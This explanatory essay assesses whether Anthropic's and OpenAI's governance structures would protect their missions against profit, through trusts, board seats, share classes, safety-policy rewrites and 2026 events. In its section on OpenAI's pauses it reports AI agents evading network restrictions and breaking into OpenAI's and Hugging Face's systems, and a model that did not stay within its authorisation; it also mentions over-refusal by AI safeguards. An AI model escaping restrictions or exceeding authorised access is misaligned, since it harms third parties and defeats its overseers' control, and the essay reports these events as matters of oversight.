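# Judging whether a company's governance will protect its mission before profit and mission have seriously conflicted

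## What is being judged, and how anything untested can be judged

Some companies raise money from investors and sell products like any other business, but also bind themselves to a public purpose, their mission, which they promise to pursue alongside or ahead of profit. The two aims are usually compatible, because a firm can make its profit by selling safe products or accurate news. The promise matters when they conflict, and for those cases such companies set up governance machinery: the boards, trusts, share classes, charters and written policies that determine who may make or block the company's decisions. A guardian is a person or body with the power to protect the mission, even against the wishes of investors.

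Outsiders usually have to judge a company's governance before it has been tested. An engineer with a job offer must decide whether to believe the company's promise to protect its mission, and so must a hospital choosing whose software to build on, or a regulator deciding how much checking to leave to the company. Investors want to know how likely the company is to put its mission ahead of profit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warned buyers of its shares that it might delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes if and when public benefit "becomes costly", but all of these people have to decide before then.

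### The parts of the machinery

A company can make a promise without creating any means of enforcing it. According to ABC News, Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto was not legally binding. Companies that want outsiders to believe their promises add some of the following.

- A board of directors oversees the company and chooses its chief executive. In an ordinary US company the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. Anthropic observed, in the 2023 post that introduced its own trust, that all these levers push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.
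- A charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document that a company files with the state. It fixes the company's purpose and its classes of shares, and changing it takes a formal vote.
- A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance the stockholders' money, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit that the charter names. Balancing leaves the result open. Delaware law lets such a board choose profit over purpose, as Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*.
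- A purpose trust is a trust that its trustees run for a stated aim, where an ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as somebody's grandchildren. With no beneficiary to take idle trustees to court, somebody else needs the right to do so. In the case of Anthropic's trust, the company and long-standing groups of its stockholders have that right, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, who helped design it as the company's outside lawyers.
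- A special voting share gives its holder votes out of all proportion to any money invested, for instance the right to elect some of the directors.
- A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls the business, usually through voting rights of that kind. State attorneys general supervise charities, so a public official has some hold on the parent.
- A written safety policy sets out which checks a product must pass before release and who signs them off. Management normally drafts it, and unless the charter or a contract stands in the way, the company can rewrite it without asking anyone outside.

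Governance mechanisms exist to handle major conflicts between mission and money, which are decisions where keeping to the mission would cost the company or its investors a large part of what they stand to gain. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave the possible example of holding back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in The Tech Portal, so two months of its entire revenue come to about $11 billion, or 1% of the $1.1 trillion at which the offering price valued its outstanding shares. By that measure, the delay would be expensive but not a major conflict. It would become one if those two months gave a rival a lead that Anthropic could never win back, and people inside the company may sincerely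 disagree about whether that would happen.

Reliability is the probability that a company's governance protects its mission when a major conflict between profit and mission arises. If *c* is the chance that one such conflict arises over some period, and *r* is the reliability, the chance that the mission loses is *c*(1 − *r*). With *c* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.5, both invented for illustration, that chance is 0.3. A company with a low *c* can keep a clean record for years even if its governance is unreliable.

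The reliability of a company's governance also doesn't include the good intentions of whoever is in charge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of its listing that "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". If he keeps that promise on his own, the company's governance isn't needed to enforce it, but it matters if he or a successor decides otherwise.

A safeguard is designed if it exists in documents but nobody has seen it work, and demonstrated once it has worked against the wishes of someone with power. Opposition is essential because trustees who elect a director whom management also wanted show little more than that the voting procedure works. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the nonprofit parent can halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who had followed the company's restructuring.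 That is about as strong as a safeguard gets on paper, but it remains a designed safeguard until the parent stops a release that the executives badly want. The same campaigners thought that how OpenAI used the new structure might matter more than the legal terms they had fought over, and they listed five indicators to watch over the following year.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei runs it with his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a Delaware public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's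 long-term benefit. The main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven seats), while a separate share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record and ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. The Tech Portal reported that the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Slowing down would now cost the founders and the company far more than it would have when the founders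 designed the trust.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring announced on 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group, can replace them at any time, and keeps the committee that oversees safety and security. It also took 26% of the Group's shares. EconoTimes reported that its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (*OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The Foundation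 therefore grows richer as the business it oversees does, whereas the share that Anthropic's trust holds carries no economic rights.

OpenAI is still private. Altman, its chief executive, said in September 2026 that it was delaying a listing amid concern over AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Brockman, its president, said in November that it would be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). Musk, now a competitor, had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. A federal jury found that he had sued too late (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026), so the substance of his complaint remains undecided.

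### Three grounds for judging an untested thing

People treat a new wine glass as fragile even though nobody has dropped it, and they walk onto a new footbridge the morning it opens. Philosophers call fragility and strength dispositions, which are properties that concern what a thing would do under some condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. Reliability is also a disposition. So a company's never having faced a major conflict between profit and mission is not by itself a reason to refuse all judgement of how it would behave in one.

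Judging something untested requires support, which for glasses and bridges can come from three sources. The first is a tested theory, such as the mechanics engineers use to calculate the stress in a beam. The second is what happened to other samples of the same kind, as when another glass from the same box broke on a kitchen floor. The third is tests of the parts, as when steelmakers pull specimens until they snap. A bridge usually has all three. A company's governance has a little of each, and each is weaker than its counterpart in engineering.

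Corporate law and the economics of incentives together come closest to a theory of how untested governance will behave. Lawyers can predict fairly well who may elect a director or call a vote, since courts have ruled on such disputes many times. They are much worse at predicting what directors will do when the law leaves the choice to them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation would not have had to sell. They could have considered the buyer's character and then either refused or accepted the offer, which makes their decision harder to predict.

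Who appoints a director, who can remove her, and whether she owns shares all make some difference, and economists have reasons to expect this. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that Anthropic's trust and founders hold the power and one either trusts them to balance society's interests or does not (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). Anthropic built its trust on the reasoning that directors who answer to people without a financial stake should weigh the public's interests more heavily. The same reasoning suggests that founders with $20 billion each will weigh those interests less heavily, and no one has measured which effect is stronger at this scale. In 2023 Anthropic itself called the design "a considered hypothesis" and the trust an experiment.

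Hardly any past cases of the same kind exist. Anthropic described its arrangement as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, relaying a CNBC report. The few public benefit corporations with listed shares include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. An assessor therefore has to build a reference class, the past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out, from less similar organizations, such as an ice cream maker with an independent board, newspapers with trustees, banks and auditing firms. Each resembles an AI company in some respects, and people can reasonably disagree about how relevant each one is.

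Past cases are also a less reliable guide for governance than for glassware, because people can study them and adapt. Designers already do, and law professors and outside lawyers helped Anthropic "red team" its trust by looking for weaknesses on paper. If they fixed the faults that made earlier guardians fail, the old failure rate overstates the risk. But people who may one day want to get around a guardian can read the same histories, which could make the old rate an underestimate. We can't tell from the cases alone which effect is larger.

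Testing the parts looks more promising, because many of them can be inspected before any conflict arises. Someone with access can check that the special share is valid, that every trustee seat is filled, and that notices reach the people entitled to them. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees of Anthropic's trust may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. A trustee could test how this works in practice by requesting information the company might be reluctant to share. Such checks catch some latent failures, which are faults in a standby safeguard that stay hidden until someone needs it.

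Tests of individual parts of a company's governance work least well for the most important part, which is the willingness of a few people to refuse their colleagues something worth billions in a major conflict. No rehearsal puts billions at stake. Governance can also be weak as a whole even when its parts are sound. For example, OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 and used it, but took him back within days.

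### A design that can change before the test

All three grounds share a weakness, which is that people inside a company can see a conflict coming and some of them have the power to change its governance first. Engineers rarely face this problem, because a bridge's girders don't change in anticipation of a heavy load.

In the 1990s, the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device on an electric wire that detects a touch and instantly switches the wire from live to dead. The wire is live until someone touches it, so nobody ever gets a shock. A guardian could similarly have real power until it decides to use it. There is at least one way this could happen at Anthropic. The approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders would dissolve the trust, and Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees in a fight over safety.

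Both companies have already changed their governance designs, though not necessarily for bad reasons. OpenAI has had three structures in ten years, and a judgment of the nonprofit made in 2018 would not have covered the for-profit arm it added a year later. When Morley and colleagues described Anthropic's trust in 2023, the trust was eventually to elect three of five directors. By the time of the listing, the board had seven seats, and the company had planned to issue the founders' 50.1% share just before the sale.

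Change can strengthen a safeguard too. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have weakened the nonprofit's control of the business, and the company revised it after objections from the attorneys general of California and Delaware and from civil society. Dorff and Whitmer, who described the revision, still considered the new plan too weak. Anthropic made a decent argument in 2023 for leaving a new design open to amendment, which is that hardly anyone gets such a design right at the first attempt, and its flaws can't be fixed if nobody can change it.

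A judgment should cover the governance as it will stand on the day of the conflict, including the rules for changing it and the people who can use them. Employees, reporters and regulators have time to object to a change that takes months and a public vote, but not to one that a few insiders can complete in an afternoon. Any estimate of reliability also needs a date, because it becomes less useful each time the company amends its charter or replaces a guardian of its mission.

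## Deciding whether the company has already been tested

In 2026 both companies gave up money or time, apparently for the sake of safety. Anthropic refused contract terms that the Pentagon demanded, and OpenAI interrupted training and held back a model it had planned to release. Whether these events show that some of the companies' safeguards work in practice depends on what would have happened if those safeguards had been worthless.

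Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that the result of a scientific experiment supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, which is one that would very probably have given a worse result if the hypothesis were false. Full marks from an examiner who gives everyone full marks are no evidence of what a student knows. Similarly, an event is evidence that a governance safeguard works only if a weak safeguard would probably have failed in the same situation.

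Let *q* be the chance that a company with a worthless safeguard would have come through the same event looking just as good. If *q* is near 0, the event was a severe test, but if it is near 1, we learn almost nothing about the safeguard, however admirable the outcome. A statistician can often calculate the equivalent of *q* from the design of an experiment. Someone assessing a company has to estimate it from the circumstances, and four questions can help.

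1. Was the cost large? If keeping to the mission was cheap, nobody had much reason to push against the safeguard, and even a worthless one would have survived. The relevant cost is the one that the people deciding expected at the time.
2. Did the guardians themselves have to act? A chief executive who turns down a sale on her own initiative shows something about herself. Her decision is evidence about the trustees only if they had to vote, refuse or dismiss somebody, or if she expected them to.
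3. Would the outcome have differed without the guardians? They can act and change nothing, by approving what management had already decided. They can also change the outcome without acting, if management drops a plan because it expects them to object.
4. Could outsiders see what happened? A trust may have passed a severe test in private. Its members would then have good evidence about their own reliability, but a regulator or an investor would have only their word for it.

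If the answer to all four questions is clearly yes, the event shows that the safeguard works for conflicts of about that size. Refusing $200 million is weak evidence that a company would refuse $200 billion. Using a power also doesn't prove that it works. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as CEO in 2023, but he returned within days.

Failures need the same scrutiny as successes. A decision that goes against the mission counts heavily against a safeguard only if a good safeguard would probably have prevented it.

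### Why an unused veto is ambiguous

If a guardian has never blocked anything, an assessor has no refusals to examine. One possible explanation is that managers take the veto seriously and avoid proposing anything they expect the guardian to block. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, meaning that people shape their proposals around what they expect someone more powerful to accept. For example, when the US Congress drops a bill because the president would veto it, the president's veto power has stopped the bill even though no veto is recorded.

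The opposite explanation is that managers ignore the veto because they know it has no force. They may believe that the trustees would never dare to use it, or that the founders would take it away first.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a further possibility in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They criticised scholars who measured power by counting who won open disputes, because people also exercise power by keeping disputes from opening. In their example, a professor privately resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing there. He may be afraid of seeming disloyal, or may have concluded that his colleagues would never support him. A trustee can likewise leave her veto unused because she anticipates management's reaction, and the minutes could look exactly like those of a company whose managers were afraid of her.

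In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that every AI laboratory should explain in public who can stop a dangerous system. In their view, an adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers. They call a stop authority with no such history "a claim, not a fact". If a laboratory has never used or tested its stop, they would accept an honest admission of that, and would prefer it to a description of the laboratory's procedures.

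Friedrich's rule suggests that a perfectly effective veto would never be used. If Anthropic's executives never propose anything the trustees would fight, even an excellent trust remains unproven under the strict view. Demanding visible refusals might even encourage guardians to start a conflict just to have a refusal on record.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to trust the company. A feared veto and an empty one both produce a record without refusals, so *q* for such a record is close to 1. The strict view therefore works well as a rule that the company has to supply the evidence. But it would be wrong to read the lack of refusals as a sign of weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may come from vigilant supervisors or from careless work that keeps needing correction.

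Deterrence also works only on people who believe in the threat. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw this point from research on regulation, which finds that a warning has little force if the company knows no order will follow. Their example is FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. It would have been a serious mistake to treat the unused power as proof that deterrence was working.

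Even without a veto, managers who anticipate a guardian's objection often leave evidence that partly resolves the ambiguity, such as a draft rewritten after a trustee's comments or a launch date moved after a committee met. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of decisions blocked. A company could publish the number of changed decisions without revealing what they were. That number would still omit plans that managers abandoned before writing them down, and outsiders can't tell whether managers dropped those plans because they feared the guardians or because they sincerely agreed with them.

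### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, is the strongest candidate for a test the company has passed. The department was already using Claude widely, under contracts that had never included mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In February 2026 the department insisted that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use". According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, drawing on the New York Times and the Atlantic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to comply.

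Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He offered to keep serving the military with the two exceptions in place, and to help with a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier.

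The two sides kept bargaining until the deadline. The Decoder reports that the remaining obstacle was the analysis of bulk data on Americans, such as location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, in return for a binding guarantee that commercial data on Americans would be off limits. The Pentagon refused. President Trump had already announced that federal agencies would stop working with Anthropic within six months, and at 5:14 p.m. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it.

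Anthropic had reason to expect a large cost. The contract itself was small, about $200 million according to Fortune (2026), but the label threatened the company's sales to every firm that did business with the military. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes court filings in which Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue in all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

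Rao was trying to convince a court that Anthropic was suffering serious harm, so his forecast may be too high. The business also kept growing. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and thezvi puts its revenue for the twelve months to the end of September at $35 billion. A loss of a few billion dollars was small compared with what the founders and investors stood to gain. The refusal was therefore expensive but not clearly a major conflict between profit and mission, unless the people deciding feared that the label would ruin the company.

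The legal consequences are still unsettled. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because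 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

All of this is fairly good evidence about Anthropic's leaders. They accepted a serious commercial risk, under a public deadline, when they could have signed. They also knew that a competitor might take the business, because OpenAI was working on its own deal. In his statement, Amodei also said that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, although that figure is the company's own.

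The evidence about the Long-Term Benefit Trust is much weaker. Amodei's statement mentions neither the trust nor the board. Shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief technology officer demanded to speak to Amodei and was told he was meeting with his leadership team. The trustees may have been involved. Kahn reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, and Morley and colleagues describe their right to advance notice of certain important board actions. Outsiders don't know whether the trustees advised Amodei that week or, if they did, what they said.

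This dispute would probably have ended the same way if the trust had had no power, because the executives already wanted to do what the mission seemed to require. It would have tested the trust only if Amodei had wanted to sign and the directors chosen by the trustees had needed to stop him.

The best case for giving the trust some credit rests on how investors behaved. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company's best-known backers had stayed silent. Fortune, citing Semafor, wrote that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up with Hegseth, and that two investment firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, were sounding out other investors about a solution. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a trade group that includes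 Amazon and Nvidia did express concern about the label. Unhappy investors in an ordinary company might have pressed the board to overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's investors may not have bothered because they expected the trust's directors to back him. Outsiders can't rule out such an anticipated reaction, but plenty of founders at private companies can resist worried investors for a few weeks without a trust.

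The governance has also changed since then. According to Anthropic's announcement, directors appointed by the trust became a majority of the board only later, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. He now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Two of the four trustees Kahn listed in October had joined since July. Even a severe test in February would therefore have tested a different board and a partly different trust.

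### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety precautions it will take as its models become more capable. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

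Anthropic could have lost more by keeping the pledge than it stood to lose in its dealings with the Pentagon, since a long pause could have ended its place among the leading companies. But no pause was due on the day of the rewrite, so Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to decide whether to honour it.

The rewrite is only moderate evidence against the safeguards. It removed a promise to put safety first as competition made that promise more expensive to keep, but a guardian who cared only about the mission might still have approved it, because a pause by one company may not serve the mission. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want stronger outside control of all the laboratories, accept that one company could pause, lose years of work and leave the world no safer. The guardian might also have refused, because a conditional pledge is easy to escape when the company itself judges whether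 its lead is significant.

The rewrite is better evidence about the leaders, who were willing to remove a costly constraint on themselves and did so openly. Later documents are consistent with that choice. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the whole industry does. An outsider who gives the leaders credit for refusing the Pentagon should also consider the rewrite. In the same week, the leaders held to two specific limits on how customers may use Claude and loosened a limit on how fast the company may build.

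The trustees had a clearer role in the rewrite than in the Pentagon dispute. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. But their advice was not binding, and the directors they had appointed were not yet a majority. Outsiders don't know whether any trustee argued for keeping the pledge, or whether the discussion changed the text. A short published statement of the trustees' view, even one supporting the change, would have made the rewrite one of the more informative events in the company's history.

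### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's interruptions followed a serious accident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, relaying a UN scientific panel's findings, add that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July.

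OpenAI then slowed down several times. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

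These decisions delayed OpenAI in a close race. The lost time may be worth a great deal, but its value is hard to estimate. A company can keep selling its existing products during a training pause. Shelving one version of a model also gives up much less than abandoning the whole line, and thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 of Astra.

A company that cared only about profit might well have made the same choices. OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm's systems, and a repeat could frighten customers and bring lawsuits and new regulation. A model that exceeds its instructions is a defective product as well as a dangerous one. Caution can also help with fundraising. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies as trying to persuade investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are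 safe. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders can stop work after a visible accident, but they are weaker evidence that those leaders would stop when the danger was less obvious and the profits were clear.

The same article covers the release of the original Astra in September, when OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity features to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic was then loosening its own safeguards after customers complained about refusals, and said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. Anthropic's earlier safeguards may have blocked many harmless requests, and OpenAI was releasing a model that had reached OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, so the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI had become the more careful company. Both decisions traded off safety against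 usefulness, and Axios doesn't report that the guardians had a role in either.

The guardians' role in OpenAI's pauses is also unknown, but an anticipated reaction is more plausible there than in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The nonprofit can halt a release, so executives who expected its safety committee to object to GPT-6.1 Astra would have had good reason to withdraw the model first. It is equally possible that they made the decision themselves and told the committee afterwards. The announcements and press reports attribute the pauses and the shelving to OpenAI as a company, which leaves both possibilities open.

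A dated record could show whether the committee overruled the executives. If the executives wanted to release the model in October and the committee refused, shelving it was a far harder test of the nonprofit's control than anything else either company did in 2026. If the executives proposed the delay and the committee agreed, it tells us almost nothing about that control.

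## Reading the documents: who can act, who can overrule, who can change the rules

OpenAI keeps private the records that would show whether its safety committee overruled the executives in September. The committee's powers are easier to check, because they are set out in charters, prospectuses and agreements with public officials, many of which anyone can read. Although these documents can't show whether guardians will use their powers, they can show that a power doesn't exist or that the people it restrains can take it away. Either finding limits how reliable the governance can be.

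### Seven questions to ask about each power

Examining each power separately helps because one guardian may hold both strong and weak powers. For example, a trust said to "control the board" may have a power to elect directors, a power to remove them and a right to advance notice of the board's plans. An assessor can ask the same seven questions about each.

1. Who holds the power? Count the people who must agree before anyone can use it, and note whether they can act directly or only by choosing somebody else who can.
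2. Who appoints and removes the holder? A guardian whose term ends next spring may need the goodwill of whoever decides on her renewal.
3. What must the company tell the holder, and when? A power to stop a release is worth little to someone who hears about the release afterwards.
4. Who can overrule the holder while the rules stay as they are? Look for tie-breaking votes, consent requirements and appeals to another body.
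5. Who can amend the rule, and by what vote? A bare percentage isn't enough. Two-thirds of all shares, two-thirds of voting shares and two-thirds of one class can be very different groups of people.
6. Who can sue if somebody breaks the rule? Check whether those people would want to.
7. What happens if nobody acts? If a product ships unless the guardian objects, a guardian who is absent, divided or badly informed has in effect approved it.

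The question of who can change the rules is the easiest to get wrong, because a merger can remove a rule without anyone amending it. Under Delaware law, the holders of a class of shares normally get a separate vote on a charter amendment that would damage their rights. They get a separate vote on a merger that would eliminate those rights only if the charter extends the protection to mergers. A merger also needs the board's approval, so guardians who control the board can still stop it.

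The answers are usually spread over several documents. Anyone can order a copy of a Delaware company's charter from the state, but trust agreements and voting agreements among stockholders are often private. A prospectus summarises them, but the contract prevails if the two differ. Words such as "generally" and "certain" in a summary usually mean that the contract contains an exception.

### Anthropic's rules in 2023

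The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect directors through a special class of shares, Class T. According to Morley and colleagues, the 2023 rules let them fill one of the board's five seats at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. Until then, the other directors could outvote the directors it had chosen on any issue.

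Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so each trustee regularly needs her colleagues' support to stay. Before making an appointment, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. They may still appoint someone the chief executive dislikes, but he always has a chance to argue against a candidate first.

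The right to sue was less helpful to the mission than it might appear, because it belongs to the company and its long-standing stockholders, whom the trustees might one day have to oppose. These holders would have good reason to sue trustees who went too far but little reason to sue those who did nothing.

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

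This last route was the main weakness on paper, though its designers intended it as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, but Morley and colleagues didn't give the percentages. The missing terms led critics to doubt the trust's power, as the title of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggests.

### Anthropic's rules in the 2026 prospectus

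Anthropic described five classes of common stock in its prospectus of 26 October 2026. Only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
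| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing directors who fill a majority of the board's seats | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit pointed out that it can't dismiss the chief executive either. Suppose the trustees wanted to stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. They could advise against the release. If that failed, they would need directors willing to vote against it, and might have to replace some of their own appointees first. The board could then order management to stop, and dismiss the chief executive if he refused. Each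 step takes time, so the trustees would need to learn of the danger early enough to finish.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four of the seven can direct it. If no majority agrees, Popular AI reports, the share's votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A holders vote. The founders also own ordinary shares, which will give each of them 1.6% of the votes after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about 11% for all seven. With the Class F share's 50.1%, they have roughly 61% of the votes on general matters, and issuing more Class A stock can't dilute the Class F portion.

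Reports differ on whether the trust can fill all four of its seats freely or needs a committee's consent for the fourth. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and leaves the exceptions to later chapters. thezvi, who read the filing closely, calls one seat "trickier" than the rest. That supports the reports that one seat has a condition attached, but it doesn't establish who must consent or what happens if they refuse.

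The cautious entry on the checklist is therefore three unconditional seats and one conditional seat. The difference matters because three of seven is not a majority. The membership of any committee with a say would matter too. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating and governance committee. If that committee had to approve the fourth director, she would help choose the person who gives the trust its majority.

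Even an undisputed right to fill a board seat provides no vote while the seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) works out who held each seat under the charter in force in early October. The trust had four directors after Narasimhan's appointment in April, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him five months later. That left three directors elected by the trust, alongside the two Amodeis and one director elected by investors. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won an evenly split vote.

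Anthropic could still truthfully describe the trust's directors as a majority of the board's *authorised* members, since that count includes the vacant seat. The vacancy is mild evidence that the trustees didn't regard their majority as urgent, but they may simply have had trouble finding a suitable person without a conflict of interest.

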